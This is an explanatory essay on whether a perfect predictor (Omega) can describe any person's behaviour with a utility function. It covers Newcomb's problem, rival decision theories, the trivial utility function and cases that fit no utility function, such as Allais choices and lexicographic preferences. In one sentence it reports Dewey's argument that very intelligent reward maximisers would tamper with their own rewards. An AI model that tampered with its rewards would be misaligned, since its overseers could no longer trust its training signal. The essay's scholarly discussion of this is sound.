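# Can a perfect predictor describe everything a person does with a utility function?

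## What are Omega and a utility function?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent chooses the option with the highest number or, when chance is involved, the highest expected number. Omega is an imagined being that predicts people's choices perfectly or almost perfectly. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices. An agent is usually a person but may be anything that can deliberate and act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine its choices, though some philosophers dispute this.

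Someone who wants to describe a person with a utility function normally has only a handful of that person's choices to work from. Omega would have all of them, and could look for a utility function that gives everything the person does a higher number than the alternatives. One easy way to do this is to assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. It is much less clear whether such a function reveals anything about the person, or whether Omega could exist.

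### Newcomb's problem

Omega is best known from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969.

A person faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the second. A being with a superb record of predicting such choices has already predicted this one. If it expected the person to take only the second box, it put $1,000,000 there. If it expected the person to take both boxes or to leave the choice to chance, such as by tossing a coin, it left the second box empty. The person knows all of this. Nozick did not specify how accurate the being is, only that the chooser is almost certain its prediction is correct.

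Most later versions make the $1,000 box transparent. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) does too, but notes that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original and that the change doesn't affect the structure of the problem. The name Omega also came later. Nozick described the predictor only as a being, perhaps from another planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it Omega in a blog post that *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* dates to 31 January 2008, and Omega became the usual name on the web forum LessWrong for the predictor in this and similar puzzles.

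The possible payoffs are these:

| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who argue for taking both boxes compare the two rows one column at a time. The being has already made its prediction, so the money is either there or not. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Taking both is $1,000 better either way, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* taking one.

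The case for taking only the second box starts from how well the being predicts. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the person makes. To find the expected payoff of a choice, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results:

- one box: 1,000,000*p*
- both boxes: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

At 90% accuracy, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, taking one box has an expected payoff of $900,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of $101,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000. This is true for any accuracy *p* above 0.5005, so the being's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance.

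Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this threshold after the magazine ran the puzzle in 1973. Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on their letters. Nozick pointed out that the figure of .5005 assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. For someone who starts with nothing and whose utility is the square root of the dollars received, the threshold rises to about .508. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or inconsistent.

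### Three decision rules

The arithmetic in both arguments is correct, but they differ in which probabilities a chooser should use. Suppose the person thinks the million is in the box with probability *q*, and uses the same *q* for both options, reasoning that nothing done now can change what the being did earlier. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*. The calculation with *p* lets the probability of the million change with the choice, because the choice is evidence about the prediction.

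Each method of calculation follows a general decision rule, which turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. A third rule is more recent.

*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs them. Choosing one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an agent who follows this rule takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they are likely to cause. The being filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose, so the choice can't affect what is inside, and an agent who follows this theory takes both boxes.

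*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of the same name, which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ranks the possible outputs by the outcomes that would go with them. A good predictor has an accurate model of that function, so an agent following the theory expects the prediction to match its choice and takes one box.

Nozick used an example to argue against relying on evidence alone. A man knows that his father was one of two men, S and T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who somebody's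 father was. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is also evidence about something the chooser can no longer influence. Nozick did not treat the comparison as decisive, because whatever makes the son's case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there is such a difference. In the smoking lesion problem, which is much like the case with the father, a defect in an artery makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A follower of standard evidential decision theory refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. A follower of functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor does contain such a model. A follower of causal decision theory smokes and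 takes both boxes.

All these agents may care about the same things to the same degree, so a utility function determines a choice only when combined with a decision rule. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over whether the evidential or the causal rule is right, and according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, no consensus is in sight.

### Outcomes, histories and policies

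Every morning a commuter sees a clear or grey sky, then walks to work or takes the bus. On the way it rains or stays dry.

An *outcome* is whatever a utility function assigns a number to. In the usual textbook treatment, an act and a state of the world together determine an outcome. For example, walking while it rains gives the outcome "arrives on foot, soaked". People disagree about how finely to describe outcomes, for instance whether getting soaked after a clear sky is a different outcome from getting soaked after a grey one.

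A *history* is the full sequence of what an agent has observed and done up to some moment. On Tuesday morning, the commuter's history might be that they saw a clear sky on Monday, walked, saw rain, and then saw a grey sky on Tuesday. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history, including those that never occur.

A policy specifies far more choices than anyone ever observes, even over two mornings. On the first morning there are two possible histories at the moment of choice, a clear sky and a grey one. On the second there are sixteen, since the first sky may have been clear or grey, the commuter may have walked or taken the bus, it may have rained or not, and the new sky may be clear or grey. A policy specifies a choice for each of these eighteen histories, but the commuter lives through only two of them. If an observer writes down what she did on both mornings,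 the other sixteen choices remain unknown, so 65,536 different policies agree with everything she did.

### From preferences to numbers

Suppose the commuter likes a dry walk best, then the bus, then a wet walk. The simplest kind of utility function, an *ordinal* one, records only this ranking, so the numbers 10, 6 and 0 work as well as 100, 36 and 0.

The *Tutorial on von Neumann-Morgenstern Theorem* states a theorem that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. When both conditions hold, one such function assigns each option the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. The dry walk gets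 3, the bus 2 and the wet walk 1.

A ranking is not enough once the commuter has to choose before knowing whether it will rain. For that she needs *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a formula that, for an act *A* and possible states *S*, amounts to

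EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S* if *A*) × U(*A* and *S*).

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to read "P(*S* if *A*)", the probability of the state if the agent does the act. For the commuter, both readings give the same probability, since walking neither causes rain nor is a sign of it. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0 and a 50% chance of rain, walking has an expected utility of 5 and the bus has 6, so she takes the bus. With utilities of 100, 36 and 0, walking has 50 and the bus has 36, so she walks. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between them differ, and that changes which act she chooses. Something other than the ranking therefore has to determine the size of the gaps.

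In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all the gambles as the person does. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. Two of the axioms are completeness (which *Expected-Utility Axioms (Von Neumann & Morgenstern, 1947)* lists as "connectedness") and transitivity, applied to gambles as well as to sure things. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains the other two, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if the person prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, some gamble between *a* and *c* is exactly as good to that person as *b*. Independence means that a part which two gambles share makes no difference to the choice between them, so if the commuter prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers "tea on heads, juice on tails" to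 "coffee on heads, juice on tails".

Continuity lets us measure the distances between utilities. We can assign 0 to the wet walk and 1 to the dry walk, then offer the commuter a choice between the bus for certain and a gamble between the two walks. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of the dry walk, the bus gets 0.6. Her preferences therefore fit utilities of 10 for the dry walk, 6 for the bus and 0 for the wet walk, but not 100, 36 and 0. Only the zero point and the size of the unit remain free, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

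### Three claims about a fit

Suppose Omega hands over a utility function for the commuter and announces that it fits her. The announcement could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the function fits what she did, so that at every history she lived through, the act she chose had the highest utility, or the highest expected utility, of the acts open to her. For the two mornings above, this is a claim about two choices.

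It could mean that the function fits what she would do in every situation. This is a much stronger claim, because it covers her whole policy, all eighteen answers. A function may match what she did on both mornings and still be wrong about what she would have done under a grey sky on Monday. Omega's ability to predict choices in Newcomb's problem doesn't guarantee that it knows her whole policy. To fill the boxes correctly, it only has to foresee the choice a person will actually make, whereas a policy also covers choices the person never faces.

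It could also mean that she is trying to maximise the function, which is a claim about how she chooses. One commuter may weigh the pleasure of a walk against the risk of rain each morning, while another takes the bus under grey skies because her mother always did. If they would act alike after every possible history, the same function fits both policies perfectly, though only one of them is weighing anything. Representation theorems show only that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms evaluates acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility", as the encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* puts it. She may not have that aim. Someone who does have it can still fail to maximise the function. For example, a borrower who wants the cheapest loan may misread a table of interest rates and sign for a more expensive one.

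## Can a predictor write a utility function that fits everything a person does?

Yes, provided that the predictor knows the person's whole policy, may give a different number to every history, and is dealing with someone who doesn't choose at random. The function takes one line to define. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave this version in 2018:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the person's policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

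Suppose the commuter walks whenever the sky is clear and takes the bus whenever it is grey. For every history that ends in a clear sky, Omega assigns 1 to walking and 0 to the bus. For every history that ends in a grey sky, it does the reverse. Each morning, the action she was already going to take scores 1. The function has to take the history into account. If it gave one fixed number to walking and another to the bus, it couldn't fit even this commuter, who walks on some mornings and takes the bus on others, let alone someone with circular preferences.

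Her policy maximises the function. No action earns more than 1 point, so no policy can total more than *T* over *T* mornings. Her policy earns 1 every morning, so it totals exactly *T*. Any policy that departs from hers even once earns 0 that morning and totals at most *T* − 1. The weather affects which histories she meets but not how many points she gets, so her expected total is also *T*, and any policy with a chance of departing from hers has a lower expected total.

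If the mornings go on forever, her total is infinite, but so is the total of someone who departs from her policy once and then follows it. The usual remedy is to give later points less weight. If each morning's point is worth a fraction γ of the previous morning's, her total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A departure on the *n*th morning loses γⁿ⁻¹, which no later morning can make up.

This is the *trivial utility function*. Some critics call it the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Whether such a function has any content is a separate question from whether it exists.

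### When the game can end early

The proof assumes that every course of action lasts for the same number of steps. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger pointed out that it can fail when a person's actions affect how long the game lasts.

Suppose a gambler is playing a game of at most ten rounds. His policy is to leave in the first round, but if he stayed for that round, he would play the other nine as well. Omega uses this policy to build a utility function that gives 1 point for each action the policy prescribes. Leaving earns 1 point and ends the game. Staying earns 0 in the first round, then 9 over the remaining rounds. The function is therefore maximized by staying, but the gambler leaves, so it doesn't fit him.

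Omega can repair this by scoring the complete history of an evening instead of single actions. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one his policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. If he leaves in the first round, as his policy prescribes, the history is very short and gets 1. If he stays, he has deviated from the policy, so the history gets 0 however he plays afterwards. Following the policy is therefore optimal, because it guarantees the maximum score of 1 whatever cards turn up, and any deviation guarantees 0.

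The repaired function stops matching the gambler's policy once he has stayed for a round. Every way the evening could continue then scores 0, so the function no longer ranks playing on above leaving, even though his policy still specifies which he will do.

A small change to the original scoring avoids both problems. Each action that follows the policy now scores 0, and each one that doesn't scores −1. Leaving at once totals 0, while staying for a round and then following the policy totals −1. The gambler gains nothing by prolonging the game, since no action earns points. If he has already deviated from the policy once, he still does best to return to it, because each further deviation loses him another point. Endless games are not a problem either, since a person who follows the policy forever still totals 0.

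### Earlier versions

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on LessWrong, described the idea before Shah's formula, in a 2010 discussion of *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. That post accepts that one could in principle model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex utility function", but argues that other models describe people better. Tyler replied that the function doesn't need to be complex. He starts with any computable model that turns what an agent senses into what it does, and runs it to see which action it produces. He then lists all the actions open to the agent at that moment, assigns 1 to the action the model produced and 0 to the rest, and has the agent perform the action with the highest number.

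The result is a wrapper around the agent. The agent behaves exactly as it did before, but the agent and wrapper together now choose by comparing utilities. The gambler's problem doesn't arise because the wrapper compares utilities only for the current choice, where leaving gets 1 and staying gets 0, without adding utilities from later rounds.

Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not decisions, because a decision rarely forces a single outcome. Tyler replied that an agent can control only its actions, and that physics and the rest of the world determine what follows. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the textbook theory assigns utilities to outcomes. Assigning them to complete histories answers it better, because a complete history includes both what the agent did and what happened, so it is an outcome in the broadest sense.

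Daniel Dewey took that approach in a draft paper that Tyler and Welch (2011) discussed online that April. The paper compared two designs for an intelligent machine. A *reward maximiser* tries to get as much reward as possible from an outside source. An *O-maximizer* has a utility function over possible histories and acts to bring about the ones that score highest. In an appendix, Dewey argued that extremely intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly, which Curt Welch took to mean that they would tamper with their own rewards. Dewey also proved that O-maximizers have no characteristic pattern of behaviour, because any agent can be written as one.

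The proof treats an agent *A* as a function that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns its next action. The utility function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one *A* returns for the part of the history before that action, and 0 otherwise. An O-maximizer with this utility function therefore gets 1 if it does what *A* would do at every step, and 0 if it ever does anything else. Dewey's function repairs the gambler's and came seven years before Shah's.

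*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the same device for a different purpose. It aims to show that, in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by giving it rewards, some reward function would make the system behave as its user intends. Let *H* be the set of all histories in which the system behaves acceptably. Every few steps, the system receives a reward if and only if its history so far belongs to *H*. A system that collects as much reward as possible will keep its history in *H*.

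Leike and colleagues require only that *H* contain at least one history. This is enough only if the system can always keep its history in *H* by its own actions, whatever else happens. For instance, if *H* contained only histories in which the commuter walks to work and stays dry, no reward could keep her history in *H* on a wet day. Omega avoids this problem because its *H* is the set of histories in which she follows her own policy, which she can do in any weather.

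Shah cited this paper as an earlier source for the construction, but awarded points for each action separately. Krueger, a co-author of the paper, noticed the difference. In the paper's version, a system gets no more rewards once it departs from *H*, so it can't gain by departing once and then conforming for a long time.

### What Omega has to know

All these functions depend on knowing what the agent will do. One of Tyler's critics complained that his function "requires you to know the action that was taken" before you can work out its utility. Tyler's wrapper gets the action by running a model of the agent, and Dewey's formula contains the agent *A* itself. A neighbour watching the commuter has neither a model of her to run nor a formula that contains her, so the neighbour can assign utilities only after the commuter has chosen, and only for the histories the commuter lives through.

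Omega, the perfect predictor, can fill in the utility function before the person acts. It contributes only the list of her actions, and anyone who had that list could work out the rest by hand.

The length of the list Omega needs depends on what the utility function has to fit. Suppose it has to fit only what she actually does. On Monday she sees a clear sky, walks and gets rained on, and on Tuesday she sees a grey sky and takes the bus. There are 32 possible histories up to her choice on Tuesday, and Omega can assign a utility of 1 to the one that happened and 0 to the other 31. The same method works for any observed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, citing Shah, that the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

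Both of her choices are then strictly the best available, because taking the bus on Monday or walking on Tuesday would rule out the one history that scores 1. But if Monday had stayed dry, that history would already have been impossible by Tuesday morning, and walking and taking the bus would both have scored 0. All 65,536 policies that agree with her two actual choices do equally well under this function.

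To fit her whole policy, Omega has to give 1 to the eight histories in which she follows it, one for each combination of Monday's sky, Monday's weather and Tuesday's sky, and 0 to the other 24. What she would have done after a dry Monday now matters. If every combination of sky and weather can happen, the number of policies that tie for first place falls from 65,536 to 256.

The 256 remain because the repair gives a score of 0 to any complete history that includes a choice she would never have made. Eight of the sixteen histories she might face on Tuesday morning already include such a choice from Monday, such as taking the bus under a clear sky, so the complete history would score 0 whatever she did next. The −1 penalties deal with these eight as well, making the action her policy prescribes the only best one at each of the eighteen histories.

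Eighteen is a manageable number, but it doesn't stay small. Each new morning multiplies the number of histories she might face by eight, just as the second morning turned two into sixteen. A full table needs one number for each action at each history:

| Mornings | Choices she actually makes | Histories her policy covers | Numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 36 |
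| 3 | 3 | 146 | 292 |
| 5 | 5 | 9,362 | 18,724 |
| 10 | 10 | 306,783,378 | 613,566,756 |
| 30 | 30 | about 3.5 × 10²⁶ | about 7.1 × 10²⁶ |

This is for someone who makes one choice a day between two options and notices almost nothing. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives the same kind of growth as a reason not to use rewards that depend on the whole history. It studies rewards that depend only on the current situation, which are standard in reinforcement learning and easier to handle. The paper proves that there are tasks no such reward can express, and provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists.

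Omega may not need the full table, because the rule "walk if it is clear, take the bus if it is grey" fills in every row for any number of mornings. Tyler similarly replied that the utility version is only slightly more complex than the simplest model of the agent. The length of the function therefore depends mainly on how regular the person's behaviour is. If the commuter's policy had no pattern, Omega would have to write out every row, and after a few months the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

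The proof shows only that the function exists, so the size of the table doesn't affect it, but size matters to anyone who has to build or learn such a function. After giving their own existence proof, Leike and colleagues add that a learned reward model might not have enough capacity to represent the function, and that learning it might take an unreasonable amount of data.

### Strict and weak fit

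If Omega assigns the number 7 to every possible history, nothing the commuter could do would score more than 7, so whatever she does is among her best options. The same is true of a neighbour who always takes the bus. The function fits everybody, whatever they do, so Omega could have written it without predicting anything.

To exclude such cases, we distinguish two kinds of fit. A function fits a person's behaviour *weakly* if no alternative scores higher than what the person does, and *strictly* if every alternative scores lower. The constant function fits every policy weakly, but it fits strictly only if the person never has more than one option. The trivial utility function fits strictly when the number of steps is fixed, and the version with penalties fits strictly even when it isn't.

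Omega shouldn't always aim for a strict fit either. Suppose the commuter buys one of two identical tins of soup and happens to take the one on the left, though she doesn't care which she gets. A function that fits her choice strictly must give the left-hand tin a higher number, which wrongly implies that she prefers it. A weak fit allows the two tins to tie, which seems to describe her better.

So ties are sometimes correct, and a weak fit is reasonable to ask for when there is some independent limit on where ties may occur. Without a limit, a constant function fits everyone because it ties all the options, and Omega doesn't need to know what a person will do to find it. The claim that Omega can fit a person is therefore worth making only in the strict sense.

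### People who choose at random

So far, the policy has given one action after each history. Leike and colleagues define a policy more generally, as assigning a probability to each possible next action. This definition also covers people who randomise, for whom a strict fit is impossible.

Suppose that on grey mornings the commuter walks with probability *p* and otherwise takes the bus. Her expected utility is

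*p* × EU(walk) + (1 − *p*) × EU(bus).

This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it can't be higher than the larger one. If walking is worth 10 and the bus is worth 6, tossing a fair coin is worth 8, and she would do better to walk every time. The coin is as good as the best act only if walking and the bus are worth the same, and then every value of *p* is equally good. Omega can find a function that fits her weakly, but the same function will also fit someone who always walks.

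Scoring longer histories doesn't help. Omega might try to favour the coin-tosser by giving 1 to any two mornings that include exactly one walk, and 0 to any other two. Someone who tosses a fair coin each morning walks exactly once half the time, so her expected utility is 0.5. Someone who always walks on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday gets 1. In general, a policy that randomises is equivalent to a lottery over policies that don't, so its expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed the highest of them.

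Omega could instead give 1 to the policy "toss a fair coin" and 0 to every other policy. That would single out the commuter's policy, but it wouldn't be an expected utility, because the number would depend on the probabilities themselves rather than on what happens. A better solution is to count the toss as an act, like walking or taking the bus. The being in Newcomb's problem already treats leaving the choice to chance as a separate act. If the commuter takes out a coin, Omega can give 1 to tossing it and then 1 to doing what it shows. The result of the toss becomes part of her history, so her policy after heads is simply to walk, and a strict fit is possible again.

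Randomness is harder to handle when it is in the person's own head. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's attention shifts between the possible results of a choice. In its example, option A pays 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B pays −500 if the first event happens and 500 if the second does. If a person gives a share *s* of their attention to the first event and the rest to the second, A seems worth 400*s* − 200 and B seems worth 500 − 1,000*s*, so A looks better whenever *s* is more than one half. Someone whose *s* varies around one half will choose A on some days and B on others, even though the options haven't changed.

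Commenters on the post argued about whether the theory treats attention as truly random. One thought that attention probably depends on features of the surroundings, and that the psychologists model it as random because the real process is too complicated. If so, Omega can include the state of the person's attention in the history, and the policy again gives one definite action each time.

If the choice really is random, a utility function can fit what a person does without fitting her policy. Suppose the commuter decides each morning as if by flipping a fair coin, she happens to walk on both mornings, and Omega somehow foresaw it. Omega can assign a utility of 1 to walking twice and 0 to everything else. This function strictly fits both of her actual choices. It doesn't fit her policy even weakly, because her policy had only a one in four chance of producing two walks, while a policy of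 always walking would have guaranteed them.

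## When does behaviour fit no utility function?

Omega's function can fit anyone who doesn't choose at random, because it can give a different number to every history. Most people who use utility functions restrict what utility can depend on. An economist usually lets it depend only on the goods a shopper takes home. An engineer training a machine usually lets it depend only on the machine's current situation and its action. Under restrictions like these, some behaviour fits no utility function, even if Omega knows all of it in advance.

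### Choosing in a circle

Someone takes A from a choice of A and B, takes B from a choice of B and C, and takes C from a choice of C and A. If utility depends only on what the person ends up with, Omega has to find three numbers such that

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).

The first two inequalities imply that u(A) is greater than u(C), which contradicts the last. Giving all three options the same utility fits these choices if a person may choose either of two equally ranked options, but it would then fit any other choices too.

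If utility may also depend on the menu, Omega has six numbers to assign instead of three:

| Menu | Utility of the option taken | Utility of the option left |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 1 | B: 0 |
| B and C | B: 1 | C: 0 |
| C and A | C: 1 | A: 0 |

The contradiction is gone because A now has two utilities, 1 when the alternative was B and 0 when it was C. Whether Omega is justified in treating these as two different outcomes is a separate dispute.

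A utility function that assigns numbers only to the options rules out many patterns of choice. With three options there are three pairs, so there are eight ways to choose from them, and six of the eight match a ranking. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion ways to choose, of which only 3,628,800 match a ranking. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 45 pairs would have about a one in ten million chance of matching a ranking.

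### What a shopper's purchases reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Under Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference*, she may not buy the second bundle on another day when she could afford the first. Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule in 1950 to chains of purchases, since preferences among three or more bundles can form a circle even when no two bundles conflict directly.

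Sidney Afriat asked in 1967 when a finite list of prices and purchases fits a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that every list fits one unless we restrict the function, because a constant function fits any list. The usual restriction is that more of any good is better. A shopper who passes over a cheaper bundle then reveals that she strictly prefers the one she bought, since she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the change on a little more of something.

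Afriat's condition is now known as the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. It concerns chains of purchases in which the shopper bought each bundle when she could have afforded the next one instead. A list of purchases violates GARP if such a chain returns to its starting point and at least one of the bundles passed over was strictly cheaper that day than the one she bought. By *Afriat's theorem*, a list fits a utility function in which more is better if and only if it satisfies GARP.

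Here is a violation with two purchases. The shopper buys only apples and pears:

| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

Each time, the other bundle was cheaper. On the first day she spent 5, which would also have bought 3 apples and 1 pear. Writing u(apples, pears) for her utility, we get

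u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1).

On the second day, her 5 would have bought 1 apple and 3 pears, so

u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2).

Each bundle would have to be better than the other, so no function on which more is better fits both purchases.

Afriat's theorem also provides a test that a computer can run on long lists. For each purchase *t*, it looks for a utility level u*ₜ* and a positive number λ*ₜ*, roughly the value to the shopper of one more unit of money. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, these have to satisfy

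u*ₛ* ≤ u*ₜ* + λ*ₜ* × (cost of bundle *s* on day *t* − cost of bundle *t* on day *t*).

For our shopper, both differences in cost are −1. The test therefore requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

If she had made the same two purchases on opposite days, she would have passed. She would have spent 4 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 5. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's method then turns them into a function for *a* apples and *p* pears:

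U(*a*, *p*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*p* − 4 and 2*a* + *p* − 4.

Both of her purchases score 0, and nothing else she could have bought for 4 on either day scores more. The fit is weak because some other bundles she could have bought also score 0. The *strong axiom*, a condition slightly stronger than GARP, guarantees that a strict fit exists.

Afriat's result covers a finite list of purchases, whereas Omega would know what the shopper would buy at every possible price. Dziewulski and colleagues report that Philip Reny extended the result to infinite lists in 2015, so the same condition applies. They also note that someone who maximises utility may violate GARP if goods come only in whole units, because the money left over after buying a cheaper bundle may be too little to buy anything. This exception doesn't apply to our shopper, who would have 1 left over, exactly the price of another piece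 of the cheaper fruit.

### The Allais choices

The next restriction concerns gambles. Expected utility lets the number for a gamble depend only on the numbers for its prizes and on their probabilities. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that tests this. It is easiest to picture as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
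|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because it makes them certain of a million, and 2B over 2A, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A over 1B requires

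u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁,

and subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

Choosing 2B over 2A requires

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀,

and subtracting 0.89u₀ from both sides leaves

0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

The two results contradict each other for any values of u₀, u₁ and u₅, so the contradiction remains even if a fifth million means less to people than the first.

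These choices violate the independence axiom, because the part that both gambles share affects which one people choose. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in 1A as in 1B, and the same in 2A as in 2B. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* describes the main objection to making independence a requirement of rationality as the fact that some people think preferences like Allais's are perfectly rational.

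Omega can still fit the choices by scoring each gamble as a whole, for example by giving 1A and 2B a score of 1 and giving 1B and 2A a score of 0. But it can't get those scores by averaging the utilities of the prizes.

A limit on an average also breaks independence, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Imagine that the commuter wants the most pleasant journey that makes her late no more than 10% of the time. A riverside path is more pleasant than the bus but makes her late 20% of the time. The bus never makes her late, so she takes it. Now suppose a neighbour will toss a coin and drive her to work on time if it lands tails, and she has to decide in advance how to travel if it lands heads. Taking the path on heads would make her late only 10% of the time overall, which is within her limit, so she chooses the path. The offer of a lift reverses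 her choice, even though the lift is the same whichever option she chooses.

### When one number is not enough

*Lexicographic* preferences rank options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first letters are the same. For example, a hiker might always take the option with more water, and compare the amounts of wine only if the amounts of water are equal. Her preferences are complete and transitive, which would guarantee a utility function if the set of options were finite. But the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that none exists when both goods can vary continuously.

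To see why, suppose the hiker has a utility function u(water, wine). For any amount of water *w*, she prefers having a litre of wine with it to having no wine, so u(*w*, 1) is greater than u(*w*, 0). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so for each amount of water *w* we can pick one fraction between u(*w*, 0) and u(*w*, 1).

No two of these gaps overlap. If *v* is more water than *w*, she prefers *v* without wine to *w* with a litre of it, so the gap for *v* lies entirely above the gap for *w*. Each amount of water therefore has a fraction of its own. But there aren't enough fractions for this, because they all fit in a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain all the real numbers between 0 and 1. So the hiker has no utility function.

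The proof needs water to vary continuously. If it came only in whole litres, the function

u(*w*, *x*) = *w* + *x*/(1 + *x*)

would fit her, with *x* for the wine. However much wine there is, it adds less than 1, so it never outweighs a litre of water. A hiker who can't tell amounts of water apart below a millilitre has a function of this kind too. And if utility may depend on the menu, Omega can once again give 1 to whatever she takes and 0 to what she leaves. It is only a single scale for all possible bundles that doesn't exist.

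When choices involve chance, three outcomes are enough to produce preferences that expected utility can't describe. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk, 6 to the bus and −*N* to a fatal accident. If walking carries a probability ε of the accident and is otherwise dry, its expected utility is 10 − ε(10 + *N*). This is more than 6 whenever ε is less than 4/(10 + *N*). If *N* is a million, she would walk when the risk is below about four in a million. A larger *N* lowers this threshold but never to zero, so no finite *N* describes someone who won't accept any risk of the accident.

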